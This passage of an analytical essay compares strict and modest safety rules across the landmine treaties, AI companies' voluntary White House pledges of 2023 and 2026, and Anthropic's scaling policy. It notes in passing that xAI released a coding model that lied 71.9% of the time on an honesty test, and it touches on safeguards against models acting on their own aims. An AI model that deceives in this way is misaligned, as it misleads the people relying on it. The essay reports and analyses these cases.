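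The theory fits these cases well, but it is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation based on political will. In the INF talks, the danger of inspection shrank partly because a new Soviet leadership judged it differently. Leaders may persuade themselves that inspections are safe or exaggerate the risks, depending on whether they want a treaty. The factory sensor is stronger evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory because it reduced what inspectors could learn.

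### Opening AI work to rivals

Large AI data centers, like battleships, take a long time to build, use huge amounts of power and are visible from space, so rival states could probably check a limit on the largest centers without much cooperation. But a satellite can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, testing it for dangerous abilities or answering customers' questions. Checking compliance with rules about training and testing would require some access to the inside.

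That access would be risky because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model and needs only the chips to run it, whereas a spy who learns how a missile works still has to build one. A developer that was following every rule could therefore have good reasons to keep a rival's inspectors out. A refusal wouldn't prove cheating, but it would leave the rival with no assurance that the developer was complying.

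*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why technologies with both civilian and military uses are difficult to control. Violations are hard to detect when the two uses look alike, and inspections expose more secrets when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Advanced AI has both problems, since the same model can write software for a bank or help plan a cyberattack.

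Several proposals aim to check AI development the way the sensor checked the missile factory, by confirming one fact and revealing little else. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors could compare these fingerprints with the developer's records, then rerun small parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protections for whistleblowers. Using several methods would make it harder to cheat by defeating just one. But some of the technology still needs development, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with it.

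Companies in the same country have an easier option, which is to let a government agency or an independent auditor see their work on the condition that it tells competitors only whether they are complying. This still risks leaking trade secrets, but it doesn't risk a military attack. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector could help states in the same way, if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq's experience shows that a state can easily lose that trust.

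Some researchers doubt that arms control is a useful model for AI. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, considers the nuclear comparison deeply flawed for military and intelligence uses of AI. She expects small groups of like-minded states to set their own standards and to use spying, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals who misuse the technology. She allows that an international crisis might make a global agreement easier to reach.

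Strict rules also tend to need closer inspection than modest ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. Similarly, one secret project would give a developer a larger advantage under a total ban on advanced AI training than under a cap that let its rivals continue at a slower pace. A total ban is clearer, so a known breach is easier to recognize, but states would have to reveal more to show that they were complying.

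## Two landmine treaties, one partial and one total

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In the 1990s governments agreed on two treaties within two years of each other, the first restricting how armies could use these mines and the second banning them. Both treaties are still in force, so we can compare a modest rule and a strict one for the same weapon.

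### Limits on mines, then a ban

Amended Protocol II, agreed in May 1996, is part of a UN treaty on conventional weapons. It lets armies make, keep and use anti-personnel mines on certain conditions. Every mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it. If an army scatters mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Longer-lasting mines are allowed only inside a marked and fenced area that troops watch. Governments could delay meeting some of these requirements for up to nine years. An army also doesn't have to maintain its fences if enemy action makes that impossible.

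The terms were modest because the talks needed every state's agreement, and the heaviest users of mines would not accept more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Supporters of a complete ban then left the UN talks. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. States that opposed a ban could stay away but could no longer weaken the text.

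In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, even if an enemy lays them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. A member can leave with six months' notice, but not while it is at war. The convention doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, so armies kept some substitutes.

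Neither treaty has routine inspections. Members of the ban treaty report on themselves each year, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of groups, compares their reports with other public information. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) covers 2024 and most of 2025. The campaign advocates for the ban, but many of its figures come from governments.

### Who joined each treaty

The Ottawa Convention, a total ban, has more members than the more modest Amended Protocol II. The convention reached 166 in 2025, while the protocol has a little over 100. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all joined the protocol and stayed out of the ban. The protocol doesn't limit how many mines a state may keep, and its members hold the five largest known stockpiles outside the ban. Russia has about 26.5 million mines, Pakistan 6 million, India 4 to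 5 million, China fewer than 5 million and the United States 3 million.

The partial treaty's modest terms did not attract every country either. Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have joined neither treaty. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since at least 1999, and Iran and North Korea have both recently laid mines along their borders.

Many of the ban's 166 members gave up little by joining, which is the selection problem again. Sixty-seven had never owned anti-personnel mines, except in some cases for training. The ban required much more of the others. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total, and 36 members had once manufactured mines. Some would have scrapped old mines anyway, but Finland probably would not have. It has a long border with Russia, waited until 2012 to join, and then destroyed about a million mines.

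### What happened to the mines

The table uses the campaign's figures to compare members of the ban with states outside it in late 2025, just before the first withdrawals took effect.

| | Members of the ban | States outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 36 former producers stopped | 4 former producers stopped, 12 countries have not ruled it out, and 4 of those appear active |
| Exports | Banned | 9 states have declared formal moratoriums |
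| Stockpiles | Over 55 million mines destroyed, 3.6 million still to destroy | Perhaps under 50 million, against an estimated 160 million in 1999 |
| Use by governments since mid-2024 | Ukraine (Thailand also accuses Cambodia, which denies it) | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia |

Members have kept some of the ban's duties better than others. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and neither has finished. Of the 32 members that still have mined land to clear, 26 have been working on it for at least 20 years, twice as long as the original deadline allowed. But members' own armies very rarely laid mines before the war in Ukraine. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. The missed deadlines count as breaches, but members' conduct still moved a long way toward what the ban required.

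Casualties fell and then rose again. Earlier editions of the Monitor put the number of people killed or injured at about 25 a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. The 2026 edition counted at least 6,929 in 2025, or 19 a day, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half were in Myanmar and Syria, both outside the ban.

These totals are a poor measure of whether governments obey either treaty, because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs and depend heavily on which countries are at war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) attributes 2,077 casualties in 2024 to improvised mines, which armed groups usually make, and 1,540 to factory-made anti-personnel mines. The figure for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011, so improvised mines don't fully account for the recent rise.

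### Whether the ban changed states that never joined

The United States is the clearest case of a state that refused to join the ban but moved toward it. In June 2022 the Biden administration used the Ottawa Convention's terms to define its own policy, saying that it would not export anti-personnel mines, or help anyone do what the convention prohibits, except in connection with the Korean Peninsula.

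The policy lasted less than two and a half years. In November 2024 the same administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in December it announced a second shipment. U.S. policy had changed between administrations before. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after the Trump administration reversed the earlier restrictions, and removed it again in 2022.

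The change in trade lasted longer. Until the American shipments, the campaign had not conclusively documented any transfer of anti-personnel mines between states since it began its reports in 1999. Some states outside the ban, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, declared moratoriums on exports. The ban probably helped, because each new member was a customer that exporters could no longer supply, much as the ozone treaty reduced the market for CFCs. But the United States stopped its exports in 1992, before either treaty existed, so the ban can't have started the change.

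The apparent fall in stockpiles outside the ban is much weaker evidence. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than five million, but did not make clear how it had counted them. If the 1999 total included the old estimate, this revision accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million or more. Several states outside the ban destroy mines, but often because the mines are obsolete.

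It is also hard to tell how much the ban has restrained states that haven't joined it. Only four of those 31 states are known to have laid mines between mid-2024 and October 2025, but most of the others were not fighting a major war and had little reason to lay any. When India and Pakistan came close to war in 2001 and 2002, both laid large minefields along their border. India has since developed new mines, and its army reportedly began receiving an order of 700,000 in 2021.

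Votes at the UN are even weaker evidence, because they commit a government to almost nothing. In December 2024, 173 states voted for a resolution urging every country to join the ban, which then had 164 members, so at least nine non-members supported it. Singapore was one, and it explained that it still thought a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

Armed groups can't join the treaty, but at least 70 have promised since 1997 to stop using mines. Some of those groups no longer exist, and none made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

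The ban seems to have influenced states outside it most where they had little to lose by following it. The major powers lost little by giving up exports once most of their possible customers had joined the ban. States that expected to need mines for their own defense mostly kept them.

### The withdrawals of 2025

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too. No member had left before. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20.

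These countries may not have needed mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal. Their commander said that more modern weapons could do the job as well or better, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Finland's military said in 2022 that it did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

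Governments may have given more weight than their generals did to Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine, or they may have wanted to show Russia that they were serious about defense. The convention's exit rule may also have led them to leave sooner, because a country that might want mines in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister reasoned similarly, saying that the country faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare for changes. A rule that is very hard to leave in a crisis can therefore lead nervous members to leave before a crisis comes.

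Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. It argued that it had joined relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to use force against it, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the convention has no provision for suspension and that it was written to apply in war, whoever starts the fighting. Canada and the UN also reject the suspension.

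The legal reply is strong, but it doesn't address Ukraine's practical complaint. Russia never joined the ban and has used mines extensively since 2022, which Ukraine's foreign ministry says gives the aggressor an advantage. Ukraine accepted American mines months before it announced the suspension, and the 2026 edition of the Monitor found that Ukraine had also been using mines.

### Whether the strict rule failed

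By late 2026 the ban had 162 members. Five of the 166 members from 2025, or 3%, had left, and Lebanon had joined in May, less than two years after a war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah on Lebanese territory. The ban, a strict rule, had lasted for more than a quarter of a century before these departures.

That figure overstates how sturdy the ban is, because many of the members that stayed never wanted mines. The members that border Russia are a better test. Of the seven besides Belarus, which is Russia's ally, only Norway has neither left nor suspended the treaty. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when relations with Russia were much better. Most of these countries kept the ban only until it seemed likely to put them at a disadvantage.

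Greece and Turkey are a more hopeful case. The two old rivals joined the ban on the same day in 2003, so neither had to give up mines while the other kept them, and both are still members. Both missed the deadline for destroying their stocks, but neither has gone back to laying mines against the other. The countries near Russia never had this kind of reciprocity, because the neighbor they feared had not joined the ban.

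However, the ban doesn't guarantee restraint between neighbors that have both joined it. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the Ottawa Convention, but in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian soldiers of laying new mines along their disputed border. Several Thai soldiers lost a foot or a leg that summer. Cambodia denies laying the mines, and the 2026 Monitor did not establish who did.

There is little sign that Amended Protocol II held up better than the total ban under the same pressure, as it should have if competitors reliably follow modest rules. Russia joined the protocol in 2005, and its mines have since contaminated large areas of Ukraine, the kind of harm that the protocol's rules on marking and self-destruction were meant to limit. Ukraine has also joined, and in December 2024 a Ukrainian group said it was raising money to make 10,000 anti-personnel mines that drones would drop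 and that would have no self-destruct mechanism. Using such mines would appear to violate the protocol as well as the total ban.

The protocol is less strict than the ban, but it still serves as a fallback. The five countries that left the ban had all joined the protocol, so they must still fence any mines they lay or limit how long those mines stay active.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

The two treaties influenced each other, so they can't be treated as independent cases. The protocol's weakness helped persuade governments to write the ban, and most members of the ban are also members of the protocol. The campaign for a ban also pressured the states that opposed it, and they could show concern without giving up their mines by joining the protocol. Some states may therefore have joined the protocol because of the stricter proposal.

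Campaigners have published a detailed report on the ban every year since 1999, but much less is known about whether armies follow the protocol's rules on fencing minefields and on self-destructing mines. As with chemical weapons, a total ban is easier to check because any newly laid mine is a breach. Fewer reported violations of the protocol therefore don't show that states obey it.

A ban on dangerous AI development would depend more on which countries join than a mine ban does. A country that stops laying mines makes its own land safer even if Russia and the United States never join. A country with no frontier developer gains much less by banning dangerous AI development at home, because a catastrophe caused by a foreign company could still reach it. Such countries may have some influence as customers, as they did over the mine trade, if they refuse to buy from developers that ignore a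 safety rule. But the major powers gave up selling mines much more readily than they gave up owning them, and a developer could likewise keep using its most dangerous models without selling them.

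## What AI companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2026

Frontier developers have also made their own safety promises. Their first major promises to a government were to the White House in 2023, and a smaller group made new ones in September 2026. Both sets are modest and carry no penalties, so they mainly test the easier half of the claim, which is that competitors will keep a rule that requires little of them.

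### Eight promises in loose terms

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The 16 companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and have outside experts do the same
- share information about dangers with governments and with each other
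- protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal employees
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can and can't do, including the results of safety tests
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand the technology

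Much of the wording was loose. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. The text set no minimum amount of red-teaming. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that none of the eight commitments specified what would count as satisfactory conduct.

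The promises were also narrow in scope. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any released by then, including GPT-4, so a company could sign it without changing the products it was already selling. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's best existing model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues took effect.

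### How much compliance the companies could show

Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They answered them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team then settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the wording evidently left room for honest disagreement about whether a company had kept its commitments.

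The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
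| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

One of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks and lists the figure for model weights as 23%. The 17% figure follows from the text, which gives Palantir zero.

### Whether companies kept the cheaper promises

The study did not measure how burdensome each promise was to keep, and the average scores are a poor guide to that. The average for identifying AI-made content is high partly because eight of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. The other eight still averaged 84%, but six of them helped run the industry group behind the main technical standard, so they were probably already doing much of what they promised.

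Companies did better on some parts of a single commitment than on others. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on AI safety, because they had all joined a consortium set up by a US government agency. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies beyond what they made public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing such information with the government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

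Public reporting shows the same pattern. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, and every company except Apple listed uses it considered inappropriate. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. This is the best evidence in the study that companies kept the easier promises more often, because they had promised to publish this information and any company that didn't had fallen short.

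Cost doesn't explain every low score. Some companies seem to have neglected cheap promises because nobody was checking. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would have cost very little. Half scored zero on offering rewards for reporting flaws, although a large technology company can easily afford such a program and has to advertise it for it to work. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points for not reporting its model's limitations.

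The companies in the fiercest competition did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This suggests that competition doesn't stop companies from keeping modest promises, but the result may also reflect the selection problem. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

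### What the scores can't show

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. The scores are least reliable for the security of model weights, because describing defenses in detail may help a thief. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to protect unreleased models, whatever they promised. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that security was poor. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each part of this commitment, so others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

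Some promises also made little sense for some signatories. Several companies mostly used or sold other developers' models and had few weights of their own to protect. Because all 16 companies made the same promises, the average looked worse than the conduct of frontier developers alone would justify.

The scoring was generous in other respects. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. On a yes-or-no question, a company that red-teamed for a week would also score the same as one that did so for six months.

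The most important gap is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. A score of 53% is some evidence of how well they complied, but almost no evidence of whether the promises changed what they did. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they had no comparison group. Their search also covered everything since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so some of the actions that earned credit may have come before the promise.

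### The review of July 2026

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

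Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The companies did worst at planning for catastrophic risks from AI more capable than people, where none got above a D+.

The experts based these grades on their own view of good practice, whether or not a company had promised to meet it, so the index is closer to a test against ideal norms than the 2025 scores are. OpenAI could show that it had met 83% of what it promised in 2023, yet it got a C for its conduct by 2026. The two studies cover different years and topics, but a company can clearly keep most of a modest set of promises and still fall well short of what these experts think safety requires.

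The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped a much more demanding promise, which was to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, the companies published fuller safety frameworks. This fits the claim's prediction that companies would retreat from harder promises and keep easier ones. But laws in the United States and Europe were about to require frameworks, so publishing them was no longer entirely voluntary.

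Companies have also abandoned restraints that had little to do with pausing. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to treat the exact grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

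### Modest rules that companies stretched

Some companies have also bent or ignored much smaller promises when they interfered with a release. Model Republic describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes in AI companies' policies.

In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

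In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear.

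The same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the model it had published safety evaluations for. Google had promised new evaluations after any material improvement. It first said the old evaluations still applied, then said it had run additional ones.

These cases count against the claim that competitors reliably follow modest rules. None of the rules required a company to stop developing AI, and xAI could have spent longer making its model honest. Google may have complied, since it says it did more testing. But in all three cases the company interpreted its own rule, and nobody outside the company could overrule that interpretation before the release.

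### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came out on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

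The accord's four parts are safety controls, an internal team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and review by an independent board committee. The controls are to monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation that leaves some questions unanswered.

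It probably requires little of Anthropic, which had already committed to outside audits, but it may require more of others. In July the Future of Life Institute's experts urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to have its safety framework audited. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A rule can therefore be shallow for the most careful company and fairly deep for the least careful one. A modest rule could do the most good at the least careful company, but it could also produce a safety team with no influence.

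### Whether the accord fixes the faults of 2023

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise about their goal and the evidence that would show success, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public check whether the companies have kept them.

The accord specifies what companies must set up more precisely than the 2023 commitments do. Whether a company has hired an auditor is a much clearer question than whether it has empowered its safety staff. But the accord is vague about what the controls must achieve, so a company could meet all four parts with weak controls.

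The 2026 pledge also fits its signatories better. Five of the six are frontier developers, whereas the 2023 list included several companies that mainly sold software built on other companies' models. The sixth, Nvidia, develops some models but mostly makes chips. It accepted the same four parts as the rest, although chips raise different safety questions than chatbots do.

The 2026 promises are weakest on public checking. The outside assessment improves on 2023, when the White House created no way to monitor compliance, but a committee of the company's own board does the final review. Unless companies publish the auditors' findings, the public can see that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

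The auditors may also need rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them. Both pieces come from people whose firms could profit from stricter requirements, but the problem is familiar. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, lenient auditors may win the most business, which would move the pressure to cut corners from developers to auditors.

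Model Republic raises the more basic objection that an audit is worth little if the company set itself an easy standard. In financial auditing, an expert body writes the accounting rules and a government regulator oversees that body. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026) that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. Companies would also need common measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find and a way to report failed checks to outsiders.

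The original accord had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and on December 3 it agreed on dates with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

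Because the accord sets dates, it will be clear fairly soon whether a company is late. The dates don't make the accord more demanding, since it is still voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish. If companies missed such easy deadlines, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they keep modest promises, but meeting them would be only weak evidence for it, because hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a model that fails the audit.

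### How antitrust law limits joint promises

The accord may be modest partly because US law makes stronger agreements between competitors risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but if it agrees with its rivals that all of them will delay, a court may see an agreement to supply less, which is how cartels raise prices. Courts are usually more lenient with joint safety standards, because they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

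Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court replied that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for slowing an AI race by agreement is uncomfortably close to the one the Court rejected.

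Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government sued the major American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the settlement barred such agreements. If AI companies could freely agree on how fast to develop dangerous abilities, they might also agree to delay expensive safeguards.

Informal approval from the White House would not necessarily protect a deal from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to prop up gasoline prices, even if federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Congress can grant an exemption.

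This risk materialized in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies actually agreed with each other. Executives can say similar things in public without a deal, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a government to slow everyone down. But a company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damages, so even a doubtful claim can discourage companies from discussing a common pace.

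Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, because companies can probably share testing methods without a waiver, but an agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend.

The Joint Commitment is on the safer side of that line, since a company that hires an auditor can still sell as much as before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less careful 11 days after the subscribers sued, when he said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one".

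Antitrust law therefore pushes companies toward weaker joint promises. In Gan's model, slowing down together reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint, but it is also the kind of promise that competitors are least free to make to each other. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-funded developers in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. A company can't meet that condition alone, and negotiating it privately with American rivals could bring another lawsuit.

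A body supervised by the government could reduce the antitrust risk. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organization that would test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A federal regulator oversees that authority under a law passed by Congress, which gives its rules some protection from antitrust claims. An AI equivalent would probably need its own law, but Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

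## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

A company that promises on its own to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, but it may have to bear the disadvantage alone. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced that promise with more modest ones in February 2026, so its record covers both a strict rule and easier ones.

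### The safety levels and the first promise

The policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modeled loosely on the precautions laboratories take with dangerous germs. ASL-2 safeguards were for the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 safeguards were for more dangerous models, such as one that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the third version of the policy.

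Anthropic promised that if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, it would stop training or hold back the release until they were. It repeated the promise in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the promise as a public commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels. With a narrow exception, Anthropic had unilaterally committed to something close to an ideal norm.

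Anthropic hoped the policy would push its staff to build safeguards faster and that rivals would copy it. It also planned to use any model that crossed a danger threshold as evidence to persuade governments to act. It knew it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, such as protecting its models from state-sponsored attackers, but it hoped governments would be helping by then.

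### How the promise loosened

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2, in October 2024, replaced this clause with a footnote that applied only if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

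The new clause covered a much more likely situation. A rogue state about to cause a catastrophe would be a rare emergency, but in a race we should expect some competitor to skip safeguards eventually. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether a competitor had met the condition.

Version 2 also relaxed some smaller rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new policy lengthened the interval to six months, because Anthropic thought rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is plausible, and the company deserves some credit for reporting such a short delay, but part of its response was to bring the rule closer to what it had actually done.

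The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two more changes, made as the company prepared to use ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

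Anthropic said it made the second change because the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a public model into helping them, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and no outsider had to approve the change.

### What Anthropic could and could not do alone

Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, before it was sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The most important safeguards were classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that the policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

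This is evidence, though from the company itself, that a unilateral promise can change what a developer does. Anthropic would have had other reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists, but a rule that made the safeguards a condition of release probably got them built sooner. Some other companies later added similar classifiers.

Defending against states looked much harder. RAND, a US research organization, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. The top level is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. RAND called it "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cites this as evidence that a company may be unable to meet the higher levels of Anthropic's policy without collective action.

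The example is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had never defined its higher levels, so it had not promised SL5. Even its current recommendation for the most dangerous models seems to amount to roughly SL4, one level lower. That might still be too expensive for one company in a close race, but it is not the standard that RAND called impossible.

Anthropic could have nominally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest and let critics see what had changed.

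### Version 3.0 and its two lists

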